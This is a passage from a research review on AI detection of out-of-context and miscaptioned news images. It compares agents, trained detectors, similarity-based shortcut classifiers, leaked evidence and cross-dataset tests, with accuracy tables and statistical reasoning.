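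The table gives percent accuracy on VERITE, scored with only two classes, true and false, and on 300 recent fact-checked claims, scored with four. More than half of the recent claims have no image.

| Version | VERITE | Recent claims |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| No reverse image search | 73.7 | 64.0 |
| No web search | 81.8 | 59.7 |
| No image search | 81.4 | 63.7 |
| No location tool | 80.6 | 65.7 |
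| GPT-4o alone | 78.7 | 35.2 |

On VERITE, where the question is usually about the picture, reverse image search mattered far more than any other tool. Web search mattered most on the recent claims, many of which are only text. The best search tool therefore depends on the kind of falsehood, and a ranking of tools on one dataset may not hold on another.

The agent without reverse image search also scored five points lower on VERITE than GPT-4o with no tools. This agrees with the XFacta finding that evidence about the event can worsen a model's judgements when there is no evidence about the photograph. One of the agent's common mistakes was to accept a claim as soon as it found any image that matched the text, even if that image was not the one in the post. However, two-thirds of VERITE's items are false, so anything that makes a model more likely to accept claims will hurt its performance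 more there than on a balanced set.

Ni removed evidence in smaller steps, using 600 posts drawn equally from NewsCLIPpings, VERITE and XFacta. E2LVLM, the trained detector that rewrites one item of evidence, was 81.2% accurate with all the evidence. Its accuracy fell to 78.4%, 74.6% and 68.1% as Ni removed a quarter, half and three-quarters of the key evidence, and to 62.7% with no outside evidence. The accuracy of Ni's own system, SAFE-MR, fell from 84.6% to 64.3%.

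If the samples had the same mix of labels as their datasets, always answering "false" would score about 55%, so these detectors had little basis for their answers without evidence. But both had learned to judge posts with evidence, and a detector trained to work without it might have done better, so the results don't show that the posts are nearly impossible to judge without a search. Adding irrelevant text also lowered accuracy, to 77.5% for E2LVLM and 82.8% for SAFE-MR.

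### Cleaning and separating the evidence

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to clean up search results. One of them, a filter that drops untrustworthy websites, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points, or three to five more posts judged correctly. One post's caption described its claim as an unconfirmed rumor, but GPT-4o accepted the post because a page in the search results supported the claim. After the filter removed that page, GPT-4o rejected the post.

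The other method had GPT-4o extract the relevant parts of the results before judging. This raised accuracy from 77.9% to 81.3% with image-to-text evidence but barely changed it with the other two kinds. It also used far more tokens.

Extraction can improve a model's verdict without improving its reasoning, as one published example shows. A post claimed that security barriers in New Orleans had been removed for repairs before the truck attack on New Year's Day 2025. With the full search results, GPT-4o called the claim questionable because none of the pages mentioned the removal. After extraction, it accepted the post and cited discussions about installing permanent barriers, but those discussions don't show that the old ones had been removed.

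The researchers then gave GPT-4o the filtered results of both text-to-text and image-to-text retrieval and compared four ways of reasoning about them:

- one step-by-step answer;
- answers to several differently worded prompts, which the model then combines;
- several answers to the same prompt, with a majority vote;
- a separate analysis of each kind of evidence, followed by a summary and verdict.

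These are the results on the 240 development posts, in percent.

| Method | All | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 88.3 | 98.3 | 78.3 |
| Several prompts | 90.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Majority vote | 88.3 | 97.5 | 79.2 |
| Separate analyses | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The scores in the first row are identical to those for filtered text-to-text evidence alone, so adding the image search results to the same prompt made no difference. Those results should have helped with the posts that GPT-4o misjudges from text evidence. When GPT-4o analyzed the two kinds of evidence separately, it caught 15 more false posts. In one example, it had overlooked a page in the combined prompt showing that the photograph came from another event, apparently because reports confirming the event described in the post outweighed it. It used the page correctly once it considered the image evidence separately.

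Separate analyses also led GPT-4o to reject eight more real posts. Some came from news organizations that had illustrated a true story with a picture from an unrelated event. XFacta labels such posts real because nobody meant to mislead. Xiao and colleagues consider the stricter verdict useful, and it would often be correct by the definition of an out-of-context pair. Still, part of the score depends on how the dataset labels posts with illustrative pictures.

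The method scored 88.6% on the 2,160 test posts (87.6% on real posts and 89.6% on false ones), well ahead of the specialist detectors tested on the same posts. It wasn't the best choice for every model. On the development set, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher with a majority vote (86.7%) than with separate analyses (81.3%).

### When the model is too weak to use the evidence

Qwen-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, gained little from searching. It scored 60.8% without evidence, and five of the eight searches lowered that score. Text-to-text evidence, the best kind for GPT-4o, reduced it to 59.7%, and image-to-text evidence reduced it to 55.7%. When given images retrieved with model-written queries, Qwen-VL-7B accepted 91.2% of real posts but rejected only 20.0% of false ones.

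When both models had evidence and used separate analyses, the version with 72 billion parameters scored 81.0% on the test set, compared with 65.0% for the small one. Xiao and colleagues don't report the larger model's score without evidence, so its advantage could come from better use of the evidence, more knowledge from training, or both.

In other settings, small models can benefit from evidence. Wu and colleagues found that web text helped untuned Qwen2-VL-7B on NewsCLIPpings. *RAMA* (2025) describes a system that combines the verdicts of several models, and reports that QwenVL and InternVL both did worse on every measure without the retrieved text. The XFacta result may therefore reflect one combination of model, prompt and search results more than the general behavior of models of this size.

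### Events the model already knows

Without evidence, GPT-4o leaned toward "real" on NewsCLIPpings and toward "false" on XFacta, where it rejected about half of the truthful posts. On NewsCLIPpings, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83% without evidence and 85% with page titles. The two research groups used different prompts, so it's unclear whether the posts or the instructions caused the difference in leaning.

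In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning on samples from four datasets. One dataset, Snopes+Reuters, is a 2019 collection of fact-checked claims about images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Real, no evidence | False, no evidence | All, no evidence | All, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 88.2 | 73.2 | 80.7 | 89.5 |
| VERITE | 78.0 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 91.9 |
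| Snopes+Reuters | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| XFacta | 51.0 | 90.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 |

The lean still reversed between NewsCLIPpings and XFacta, so the difference in prompts between the two groups is probably not the main cause. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is what GPT-4o remembers from training. The three older datasets cover events that may appear in its training data, while XFacta's posts are all more recent than that data. A model that was not trained on any account of an event may treat the report as invented, which would explain why GPT-4o rejected many real posts and why searching helped so much.

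But these datasets differ in content as well as age. NewsCLIPpings contains newspaper captions with swapped photographs, while XFacta contains social media posts with several kinds of falsehood. Some swaps are visibly implausible, so a model can reject them without remembering anything. The claims in Snopes+Reuters may also be easy for reasons unrelated to their age.

Rothermel and colleagues provide a better test of memory, since they collected the claims in VeriTaS in the same way from 2020 to early 2026. Errors rose on claims from after the end of a model's training data, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average error without search went from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Claims with videos are harder to check and made up a growing share over the same years, but errors also rose on text-only claims. This is good evidence that familiarity with past events inflates scores on older benchmarks,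 although it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's 80.7% on NewsCLIPpings comes from memory.

XFacta now has this problem. GPT-5.2's training data runs to the end of August 2025, four months after the last post in the original dataset. Xiao and colleagues had foreseen this and planned to keep adding posts, with their detector suggesting labels for people to check. They released 500 more from June and July 2025, but those also predate the cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues noted in 2026 that the dataset had not changed for more than eight months. If a current model did well on XFacta without being given evidence, it would be hard to tell whether it had memorized the posts.

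### Do newer models make the same trade?

When GPT-4o could read search results, it did better on real posts and worse on false ones. The VeriTaS tests from early 2026 offer a way to check whether later models show the same pattern. In these tests, the models wrote up to five search queries per claim. The table shows the average error on all claims, including videos and text-only claims, and lower is better.

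| Model | Acceptable claims, no search | Acceptable claims, search | False or misleading claims, no search | False or misleading claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.418 | 1.362 | 0.247 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.643 | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.544 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.161 | 0.337 | 0.202 |

Without search, all four models did worse on acceptable claims than on false ones, as GPT-4o had on XFacta. Newer models evidently also tend to reject unfamiliar news. Search reduced this tendency in the three newer models. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more errors on false claims, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on both kinds of claim.

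Adding text evidence therefore doesn't always cause this trade-off. A stronger model can apparently use reports that confirm an event without becoming too likely to accept false claims. But VeriTaS has no separate score for out-of-context images, where a model that searches only by text could still confirm the event and miss that the image doesn't belong to it.

### Deepfake detectors as evidence

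Some fact-checking systems also give their language model the output of a deepfake detector, a program that looks for signs that an image was edited or generated. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tested whether this helps by running their system with and without a detector's verdict and confidence score among the evidence. In this system, a multimodal language model plans searches and other checks on the text and the image. Two copies of a model then debate the findings, one as a skeptic and one as a supporter, and a third gives the final verdict.

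On MMFakeBench, adding the detector lowered accuracy from 82% to 76% and the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.74. On DGM4, the dataset of manipulated news images and captions, the F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

Sagar and colleagues attribute the drop to confusion between an authentic image and a true claim. Most false posts in MMFakeBench have nothing visibly wrong with the image, so the detector labels it real. That label may be correct about the image, but the language model can take it as support for the caption.

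This can't be the whole explanation, because the system also rejected more truthful posts on MMFakeBench when it had the detector's output. The detector's false alarms about ordinary photographs probably contributed. On DGM4, where many images are altered, errors often occurred because the detector missed the alteration. In one case, it classified a realistic face swap as authentic with high confidence. The system then cut short its analysis of the image, both debaters cited the detector, and the final verdict was "real".

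A more accurate deepfake detector might still help with altered images, since the five that Sagar and colleagues tested separately were weak on these datasets, with F1 scores no higher than 0.53. The researchers didn't test whether the system would do better if its instructions explained that an authentic image can have a false caption.

*Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026), a paper on detecting fake images, describes a more cautious way to use such tools, in which a separate language-model agent reviews each detector's output before the rest of the system receives it. The agent is given a description of the edits the detector is designed to find, and decides whether the output is credible evidence for that image. For out-of-context images, a similar check would also need to determine whether the evidence concerns the photograph, the event in the caption, or the connection between them.

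## Tests with simple classifiers: how much the benchmark gives away

A high score on NewsCLIPpings is evidence of fact-checking only if detectors that don't check facts score lower. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Similarity over Factuality* with classifiers that can't check facts. The classifiers receive only six numbers for each image-caption pair, each measuring how similar two items are, yet they scored about as high as detectors built on language models with billions of parameters.

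### Six similarities

The method, MUSE (short for "multimodal similarities"), uses the web evidence that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected, but keeps only two items of it per pair. From the pictures that the caption search found, it keeps the one most like the image under test. From the texts that the image search found, it keeps the one most like the caption. CLIP turns the image, the caption and these two items into vectors, and MUSE compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

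$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Four items form six pairs, so there are six results.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on these numbers. A decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether a similarity exceeds some threshold, scored 88.4% on the NewsCLIPpings test set, the same as SNIFFER. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many such trees, scored 90.2%, and a small neural network scored 90.0%. E2LVLM and TRUST-VL, released the following year, reached 89.9% and 90.35%.

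The pattern is also easy to learn. The random forest kept most of its accuracy when trained on 1% of the training set, about 710 pairs, and some of it even with 36 pairs.

The next table shows the neural network's accuracy in percent when given only one of the six similarities as input. The VERITE column covers the truthful and out-of-context items, on which always answering "truthful" scores 51.1%.

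| Similarity between | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Image and retrieved picture | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| Caption and retrieved text | 71.8 | 52.2 |
| Retrieved picture and retrieved text | 68.7 | 56.1 |
| Caption and retrieved picture | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| Image and retrieved text | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| All six | 90.0 | 80.5 |

The figure in the first row requires no web search. It is surprisingly high, given that Luo and colleagues had filtered NewsCLIPpings until CLIP preferred the true picture to its substitute only half the time. This is probably because MUSE uses a larger version of CLIP than the filter did. If so, a benchmark that one model can't solve may be easy for a stronger version of the same model.

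Part of MUSE's lead over older detectors comes from using a larger version of CLIP, which produces better vectors. With a smaller version, the neural network scored 85.4%, barely above the 84.7% of the consistency-checking network, which used a CLIP of that size.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a more complex detector, AITR. It passes the CLIP vectors and the six similarities through a stack of attention layers, then combines the summaries from every layer into a prediction. AITR reached 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings, higher than any of the language-model detectors on the same test set. Without the six similarities it scored 89.4%, slightly less than the small network that used only those similarities. On VERITE's truthful and out-of-context items, removing them lowered AITR's score from 81.0% to 71.0%.

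### Why a search gives the answer away

The truthful pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four large news organizations, whose pages search engines index thoroughly. A search with the photograph from one of these pairs will often find the original article or a closely related one, with a caption much like the one being tested. A search with the caption will often find the same photograph. In one published example, the image had a similarity of 0.907 to the retrieved picture, and the caption had a similarity of 0.597 to the retrieved text.

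If the software has swapped the photograph, the image search still finds the photograph's original article, but that article is about something else. The similarities are then lower, so a classifier only needs to learn a threshold.

This is a shortcut because MUSE measures only whether something similar to the pair already exists on the web. Fact-checkers also search for a photograph's original context, but they read the page and compare it with the claim. The two methods give nearly the same answer for swapped pairs, because nobody ever published those pairs. With real misinformation, the web may already contain many copies of the same photograph with the same false caption by the time anyone checks a popular post, and each copy makes MUSE more likely to rate the post as truthful. A truthful photograph that a bystander has just uploaded may have no match.

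Abdelnabi and colleagues had seen part of this problem. Their network's score fell by about four points when they deleted exact matches from the same website. Near-copies and copies on other sites are harder to remove.

### A rule that accepts miscaptioned images

The medians that Papadopoulos and colleagues published for three of the similarities show what happens when a classifier trained on swapped photographs meets a false caption. A simple rule can be fitted to the two NewsCLIPpings rows in the table below. For each similarity $k$, let $m_k$ be the midpoint between the truthful and out-of-context medians, and $h_k$ half the distance between them. The score of an item is

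$$z = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{s_k - m_k}{h_k},$$

and the rule accepts the item as truthful if $z$ is positive. By construction, the NewsCLIPpings medians score +1 and −1.

| Items | Image and caption | Image and retrieved picture | Caption and retrieved text | Score $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, truthful | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 | +1.00 |
| NewsCLIPpings, out of context | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 | −1.00 |
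| VERITE, truthful | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 | +0.42 |
| VERITE, out of context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 | −0.67 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 | +0.53 |

For the miscaptioned images, the calculation is

$$z = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.29-0.23}{0.04} + \frac{0.82-0.80}{0.11} + \frac{0.46-0.475}{0.155}\right) \approx 0.53.$$

The rule accepts them and rates them slightly more truthful than VERITE's truthful items. This is only an illustration, since the medians don't describe any single item and the real classifiers use all six similarities.

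The real classifiers fail in the same way. MUSE's neural network caught 42 of the 338 miscaptioned images (12.4%), and AITR caught 13.0%. MUSE's network also rejected 10.1% of the truthful items, so its accuracy on the two classes was 51.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. But it caught 70.8% of VERITE's out-of-context items.

This is expected, because CLIP's vectors hardly change when one detail of a caption changes. The classifiers' training data also contained no miscaptioned images, so nothing in their training favored using other cues.

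The last similarity, between the caption and the best-matching text, is higher for VERITE's false captions (0.46) than for its true ones (0.32), the reverse of what would be expected. VERITE uses the same photograph for a truthful item and a miscaptioned one, so an image search should find much the same pages for both. Many of those pages are probably fact-checks, whose headlines repeat the false claim in order to question it. MUSE can't distinguish these headlines from ones that confirm the claim.

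In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the same group (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) tested MUSE on X-POSE, a dataset they built from 5,704 posts on X that users had annotated through Community Notes. About half of the posts were truthful, and the group left out manipulated and AI-generated images. They trained MUSE, other detectors and their own detector, TRENT, on this dataset. TRENT is a small network that compares the image and the caption separately with all the evidence. The first two columns below give accuracy and the third gives macro-F1, all in percent.

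| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE, truthful and out of context | X-POSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 90.0 | 80.5 | 53.4 |
| AITR | 93.3 | 81.0 | 58.5 |
| TRENT | 92.5 | 79.6 | 63.1 |

When the training posts predated the test posts, MUSE's score fell to 49.4%. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that X-POSE avoids the shortcut. That seems right, though the low scores also have other causes. Some labels are wrong. One post counted as misinformation was a joke, and only 7 of 192 raters had found its note helpful. On the 120 test posts whose notes had the most support, TRENT's score rose to 70.8% but MUSE's only to 57.3%, so similarity remains a weak signal even with cleaner labels.

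### Leaked evidence

Search results can also give the answer away if they contain someone else's verdict. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured such leaks in MultiFC, a dataset of text claims. They counted evidence as leaked if it came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true, and detected it through telltale web addresses and phrases. By this measure, 69.7% of the false claims had leaked evidence. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining false claims and found leaks in about a third, which suggests a total near 80%. Blocking the fact-checkers' own sites would not have removed all the leaks, because other publishers repeat their conclusions.

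Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, made a similar estimate for image-caption datasets. They trained a classifier to sort news articles into fact-checks, credible reports and unreliable reports, then applied it to page titles returned by image searches. It labeled 14.1% of the titles for the NewsCLIPpings test set as fact-checks. In VERITE, the share was 14.5% for out-of-context items and 45.2% for truthful and miscaptioned ones.

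These are rough figures, since the classifier sorted only 79.5% of titles correctly on its own test data. If its errors fall evenly on the two wrong classes, it mistakes about one ordinary title in ten for a fact-check. The true share $x$ then satisfies

$$0.795\,x + 0.1025\,(1-x) = \text{measured share},$$

which gives about 6% for NewsCLIPpings and 50% for VERITE's truthful and miscaptioned items. Fact-checks are therefore a minor problem in NewsCLIPpings, where the original articles give away far more, and a serious one in VERITE.

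A fact-check's title doesn't always state its verdict. One title in VERITE's evidence is only a question about whether a NASA photo shows a "portal" on Mars. A detector given only titles would have to infer from the question that the claim is doubtful, while one given the whole page could copy the verdict. Chrysidis and colleagues expected detectors to lose accuracy without leaked evidence, but did not test this.

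Lu and Setiawan (2026) did test it in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, using text claims and an untuned language model, Qwen3-14B. They started with the evidence in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims, removed pages from fact-checking sites, and recovered publication dates for the evidence that remained. The model then judged 2,513 claims twice, once with only the pages known to predate the claim and once with all of them. The later pages raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%.

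Hindsight explains at most part of that gain. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page that they could date to before the claim, so the restricted version gave the model nothing to read. On the other claims, adding the later pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points. This is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the restricted version also left out undated pages. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the later pages made no difference, but 91% of the evidence used there would have passed the date filter anyway.

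Papadopoulos and colleagues made a similar comparison for posts with images in X-POSE, where 49.9% of the retrieved articles were newer than the post. When they allowed only older articles, macro-F1 fell from 57.2% to 54.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 61.3% to 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 63.1% to 62.2% for TRENT. The scores of Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini hardly changed. Newer articles may help more on datasets built from fact-checks, where a search is more likely to find a page about the exact claim.

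Newer datasets try to prevent these problems. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition that restricts the evidence to pages published before the claim. *RW-Post* (2025) addresses a visual version of the problem by removing images marked with words such as "fake", which fact-checkers often stamp across pictures.

A date filter can't remove what a model memorized in training, however. In another experiment, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without evidence and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, because the model also rejected more false claims. Placeholders remove useful information as well as cues for memory, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training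 text predates nearly all the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more true claims with placeholders than with names. They conclude that Qwen3-14B had mostly been recalling how the events turned out.

### Do language models use the shortcut?

MUSE shows that a detector can score 90% on NewsCLIPpings without checking facts. It doesn't show that SNIFFER or TRUST-VL gets its score that way, since two detectors can agree on nine pairs in ten for different reasons.

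Without web evidence, tuned Qwen2-VL scored 78.9%, GPT-4o 83% and SNIFFER 83.1%, all close to the 80.7% that a single similarity score achieves. TRUST-VL's accuracy was also in this range, at 81.96%, when Yan and colleagues replaced its evidence with irrelevant items. The trained models may have learned where similarity separates truthful from swapped pairs. GPT-4o could not have learned this, because it was not trained on the benchmark, so its similar score probably has a different cause.

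VERITE gives better evidence, at least for one system. MUSE's results on each class imply an accuracy of about 57.5% on the whole of VERITE when the two false classes are combined. DEFAME, the GPT-4o agent, scored 83.9% on that task, so it can't be relying on the same rule. Its score doesn't rule out the shortcut for detectors trained on NewsCLIPpings, which could easily have learned it in training.

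Comparing the errors of MUSE and a language model would be a simple test of whether both use the same cue. If each got 10% of the 7,264 test pairs wrong and their errors were unrelated, they should share about 73 errors. Several hundred shared errors would suggest a common cue, although some pairs may be hard for any method.

Changing the evidence would be more conclusive. A researcher could take a truthful pair whose search found the original article and alter one fact in the retrieved text, such as the year or the name of the town. The similarities would hardly change, so a detector that depends on them would still accept the pair, while one that checks the facts should reject it. The researcher could also reword the evidence heavily without changing its facts. The similarities would fall, but a detector that checks the facts should give the same verdict as before.

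A test can also swap evidence between items. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about videos, swapping either the sound or the pictures between clips. This broke the connection with the question but left the input looking and sounding normal. Swapping the pictures lowered accuracy much more than swapping the sound, so the models relied mainly on the pictures. For out-of-context images, the most useful swap would be between items with equally high similarities but different facts.

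No published study appears to have run such a test on a multimodal detector of out-of-context images. Yan and colleagues' experiment comes close, but random evidence differs from the original in both similarity and content, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment in *Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025) has the same limitation. In it, SNIFFER's accuracy on NewsCLIPpings fell to about 76% when AI-generated material polluted its evidence. Both experiments show how much a detector depends on its evidence, but not how it uses that evidence. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) runs a more targeted test on misinformation detectors in general. It uses a language model to plant misleading surface patterns in test items and checks whether detectors follow them.

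Similarity may mislead even an untuned model. Xiao and colleagues argue that retrieved pictures are weak evidence against out-of-context posts because a well-chosen photograph resembles genuine pictures of the claimed event. DEFAME tends to accept a claim based on any matching image, which fits this argument.

### Training on falsified captions

Part of the remedy is to train detectors on false captions as well as swapped photographs. *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a dataset, "MisCaption This!". The researchers gave LLaVA news photographs with their true captions and had it write false ones.

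Most instructions produced captions that were too easy to spot, so the researchers tried each instruction on 1,000 captions and asked LLaVA itself to tell the results from the originals. A plain request for a false caption that would spread misinformation failed because LLaVA sorted the captions correctly 83.5% of the time. The better instructions produced false captions for 35,536 photographs. For a picture of flooded streets in York, where residents had been evacuated, one false caption describes them enjoying a leisurely swim. Older methods would only swap a name, such as replacing York with San Francisco.

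The team also designed a detector, LAMAR, which tries to work out what the true caption would have been. It receives CLIP's vectors for the image and for a caption that may be false, and predicts the vector $\hat{C}$ of the true caption $C$. A second network uses the prediction along with the original vectors to reach a verdict. Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{verdict}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(C_i - \hat{C}_i\big)^2.$$

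A caption is suspect if its vector is far from the predicted one. A learned gate weights each part of the prediction. LAMAR uses no web evidence, because the researchers were concerned about leaks and shortcuts.

The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent on VERITE's truthful and miscaptioned items after training on three datasets. NESt contains captions with swapped names. CHASMA, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced together with VERITE, pairs news photographs with misleading texts written by Reddit users. None of the detectors used web evidence.

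| Detector | MisCaption This! | NESt | CHASMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 62.9 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| LAMAR without reconstruction | 62.7 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| LAMAR | 66.0 | 61.2 | 59.8 |

The new captions helped every detector, though NESt has more than twenty times as many false examples. LAMAR scored 4.8 points higher when trained on them than on NESt, and 6.2 points higher than on CHASMA (the published gains of 7.8% and 10.4% are relative). Predicting the true caption added another 3.3 points. Harder training captions seemed to matter more than a good score on the synthetic data. Across versions of the dataset, accuracy on its own test set had a slight negative correlation with accuracy on VERITE.

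Still, 66.0% is modest, and the detector may not have reached it by comparing images with captions. In the original VERITE study, a model that read only the captions scored as high as 64.8% on these items, about eight fewer correct answers out of 676. The 2025 study doesn't report results for a caption-only detector trained on the new data. It also chose among versions of the dataset by their results on VERITE, which probably makes the final score somewhat too high.

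In the three-way test, which includes out-of-context items, LAMAR's improvement in detecting miscaptioned images came with a drop in recognizing truthful items. After training on CHASMA and NewsCLIPpings, it detected 18.1% of the miscaptioned images and recognized 89.6% of the truthful items. With "MisCaption This!", both figures were 58.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.2%. LAMAR had become much more likely to label a caption false, but not much better at distinguishing false captions from true ones. Without a search, it has little evidence to use when a caption changes only the year of the photograph.

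## Tests on datasets the detectors were not trained on

A cross-dataset test checks a detector on a dataset it was not trained on. If a detector's accuracy on NewsCLIPpings depends on a shortcut, its accuracy should fall on a dataset that lacks the shortcut. But if the same kind of software made both datasets, the shortcut may work on both, and a high score on the second would be weak evidence that the detector doesn't rely on it.

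The strength of a test on a new dataset depends on what changes between training and testing. Researchers have tested detectors on other sets of automatically mismatched images and captions, on real misinformation, on other types of falsehood, and on news from other outlets, but they have barely begun to test them in other languages.

### Another set of automatic swaps

Qi and colleagues tested SNIFFER on News400 and TamperedNews, two older datasets of news texts and photographs. Each false pair in this test combines a text with one of the $k$ images that look most like its original photograph. A smaller $k$ makes the test harder because the substitute is a closer match.

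SNIFFER did much better than Cross-Modal Context Similarity on both datasets at every level of difficulty. Cross-Modal Context Similarity, a method from the study that introduced both datasets, describes the photograph with scene labels and measures how close in meaning those labels are to the text.

Qi and colleagues conclude that SNIFFER generalizes across datasets, but their evidence covers only transfer to a similar dataset. SNIFFER's training set, NewsCLIPpings, also uses automatic swaps, so any cues it learned for spotting them would help here too. The comparison method is weak because scene labels can't distinguish one politician's press conference from another's. The test included no other detector trained on NewsCLIPpings, so we can't tell from it whether SNIFFER transfers better than such detectors.

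### From automatic swaps to VERITE

Yan and colleagues ran a harder test on 400 items from VERITE, half truthful and half false. They compared SNIFFER and TRUST-VL, both trained on NewsCLIPpings, with general models not trained for the task, including o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released after GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
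| TRUST-VL | 90.4 | 73.8 | −16.6 |
| SNIFFER | 88.9 | 72.5 | −16.4 |
| o1 | 86.8 | 71.8 | −15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 67.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.9 | 70.0 | −0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 53.9 | 52.5 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.9 | 52.8 | +6.9 |

With only 400 items, chance has a large effect. The 95% margin of error for SNIFFER's score on VERITE is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{400}} \approx 0.044,$$

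or 4.4 percentage points either way. The margins for the other models are about the same.

Since all the models judged the same items, a comparison between two of them depends only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. TRUST-VL beat SNIFFER by 1.25 points, or five items. Even if they differed on only those five, all five would favor the same detector by chance about 6% of the time. The gap is therefore too small to establish that TRUST-VL is better on VERITE.

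TRUST-VL leads GPT-4o by 25 items. If the two models' errors were unrelated, this lead would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level. But models tend to fail on the same hard items, which makes a lead of this size less likely to be chance, so it is probably real. SNIFFER's ten-item lead over Qwen2-VL is probably too small to show a real difference.

The drops of 15 to 19 points from NewsCLIPpings to VERITE are far too large to be chance, but we can't tell from them alone how much SNIFFER's training failed to transfer. SNIFFER and TRUST-VL may have learned patterns specific to NewsCLIPpings. However, GPT-4o and o1 were not trained on that benchmark and lost about as much, so VERITE may simply be harder. The two OpenAI models may also have memorized many of the news stories in NewsCLIPpings.

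A better measure is each detector's accuracy gain over the model it was built from. SNIFFER was 35.0 points more accurate than InstructBLIP on NewsCLIPpings and 20.0 points more accurate on VERITE. TRUST-VL's gain over LLaVA-1.5 was 44.5 points on NewsCLIPpings and 21.0 on VERITE, so roughly half of each detector's gain carried over. Part of the gain on VERITE may come from the detectors' web evidence or from learning to answer in the right format.

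Qwen2-VL, a newer general model that was not trained to detect out-of-context images, nearly matched SNIFFER on VERITE. SNIFFER led by only 2.5 points there, compared with 17.9 on NewsCLIPpings.

The choice of false items could also affect these scores. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the false items were miscaptioned images, which the similarity-based classifier MUSE rarely caught. AITR scored 81% on VERITE, higher than any score in the table, but that figure covers only truthful and out-of-context items, so it isn't directly comparable.

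Results for the same model also differ between studies. GPT-4o scored 67.5% in the test by Yan and colleagues, while Xiao and colleagues measured 80.1% without evidence and 91.9% with it on another sample from VERITE. The gap between the studies is larger than that between the best detector and GPT-4o in the table, so the choice of prompt, search results and items can evidently matter more than the choice of detector.

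### Other types of falsehood

Yan and colleagues also tested the models on false text and altered pictures. They took 400 items, half truthful and half false, from each of two datasets. MOCHEG contains text claims that journalists had checked, and Fakeddit-M is the part of a Reddit dataset that contains manipulated images. The accuracies below are in percent.

| Model | MOCHEG | Fakeddit-M |
|---|---|---|
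| TRUST-VL | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| o1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| SNIFFER | 53.8 | 53.5 |

SNIFFER's scores are within the margin of error of 50%, so it may have done no better than guessing. Part of the reason is that SNIFFER learned to judge whether a photograph belongs with a caption, and a false claim can appear beside a photograph that fits it.

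However, SNIFFER also did worse than untuned InstructBLIP, by 9.5 points on MOCHEG and 11.3 on Fakeddit-M, differences too large to be due to chance. Training for out-of-context images, or the rest of SNIFFER's procedure, seems to have weakened its general ability to recognize false posts. A platform checking all kinds of posts could therefore do worse with SNIFFER than with the untuned model.

TRUST-VL did well on both datasets, but its training already included false text and manipulated pictures from other sources. The test therefore shows only that it can handle new examples of types it was trained on.

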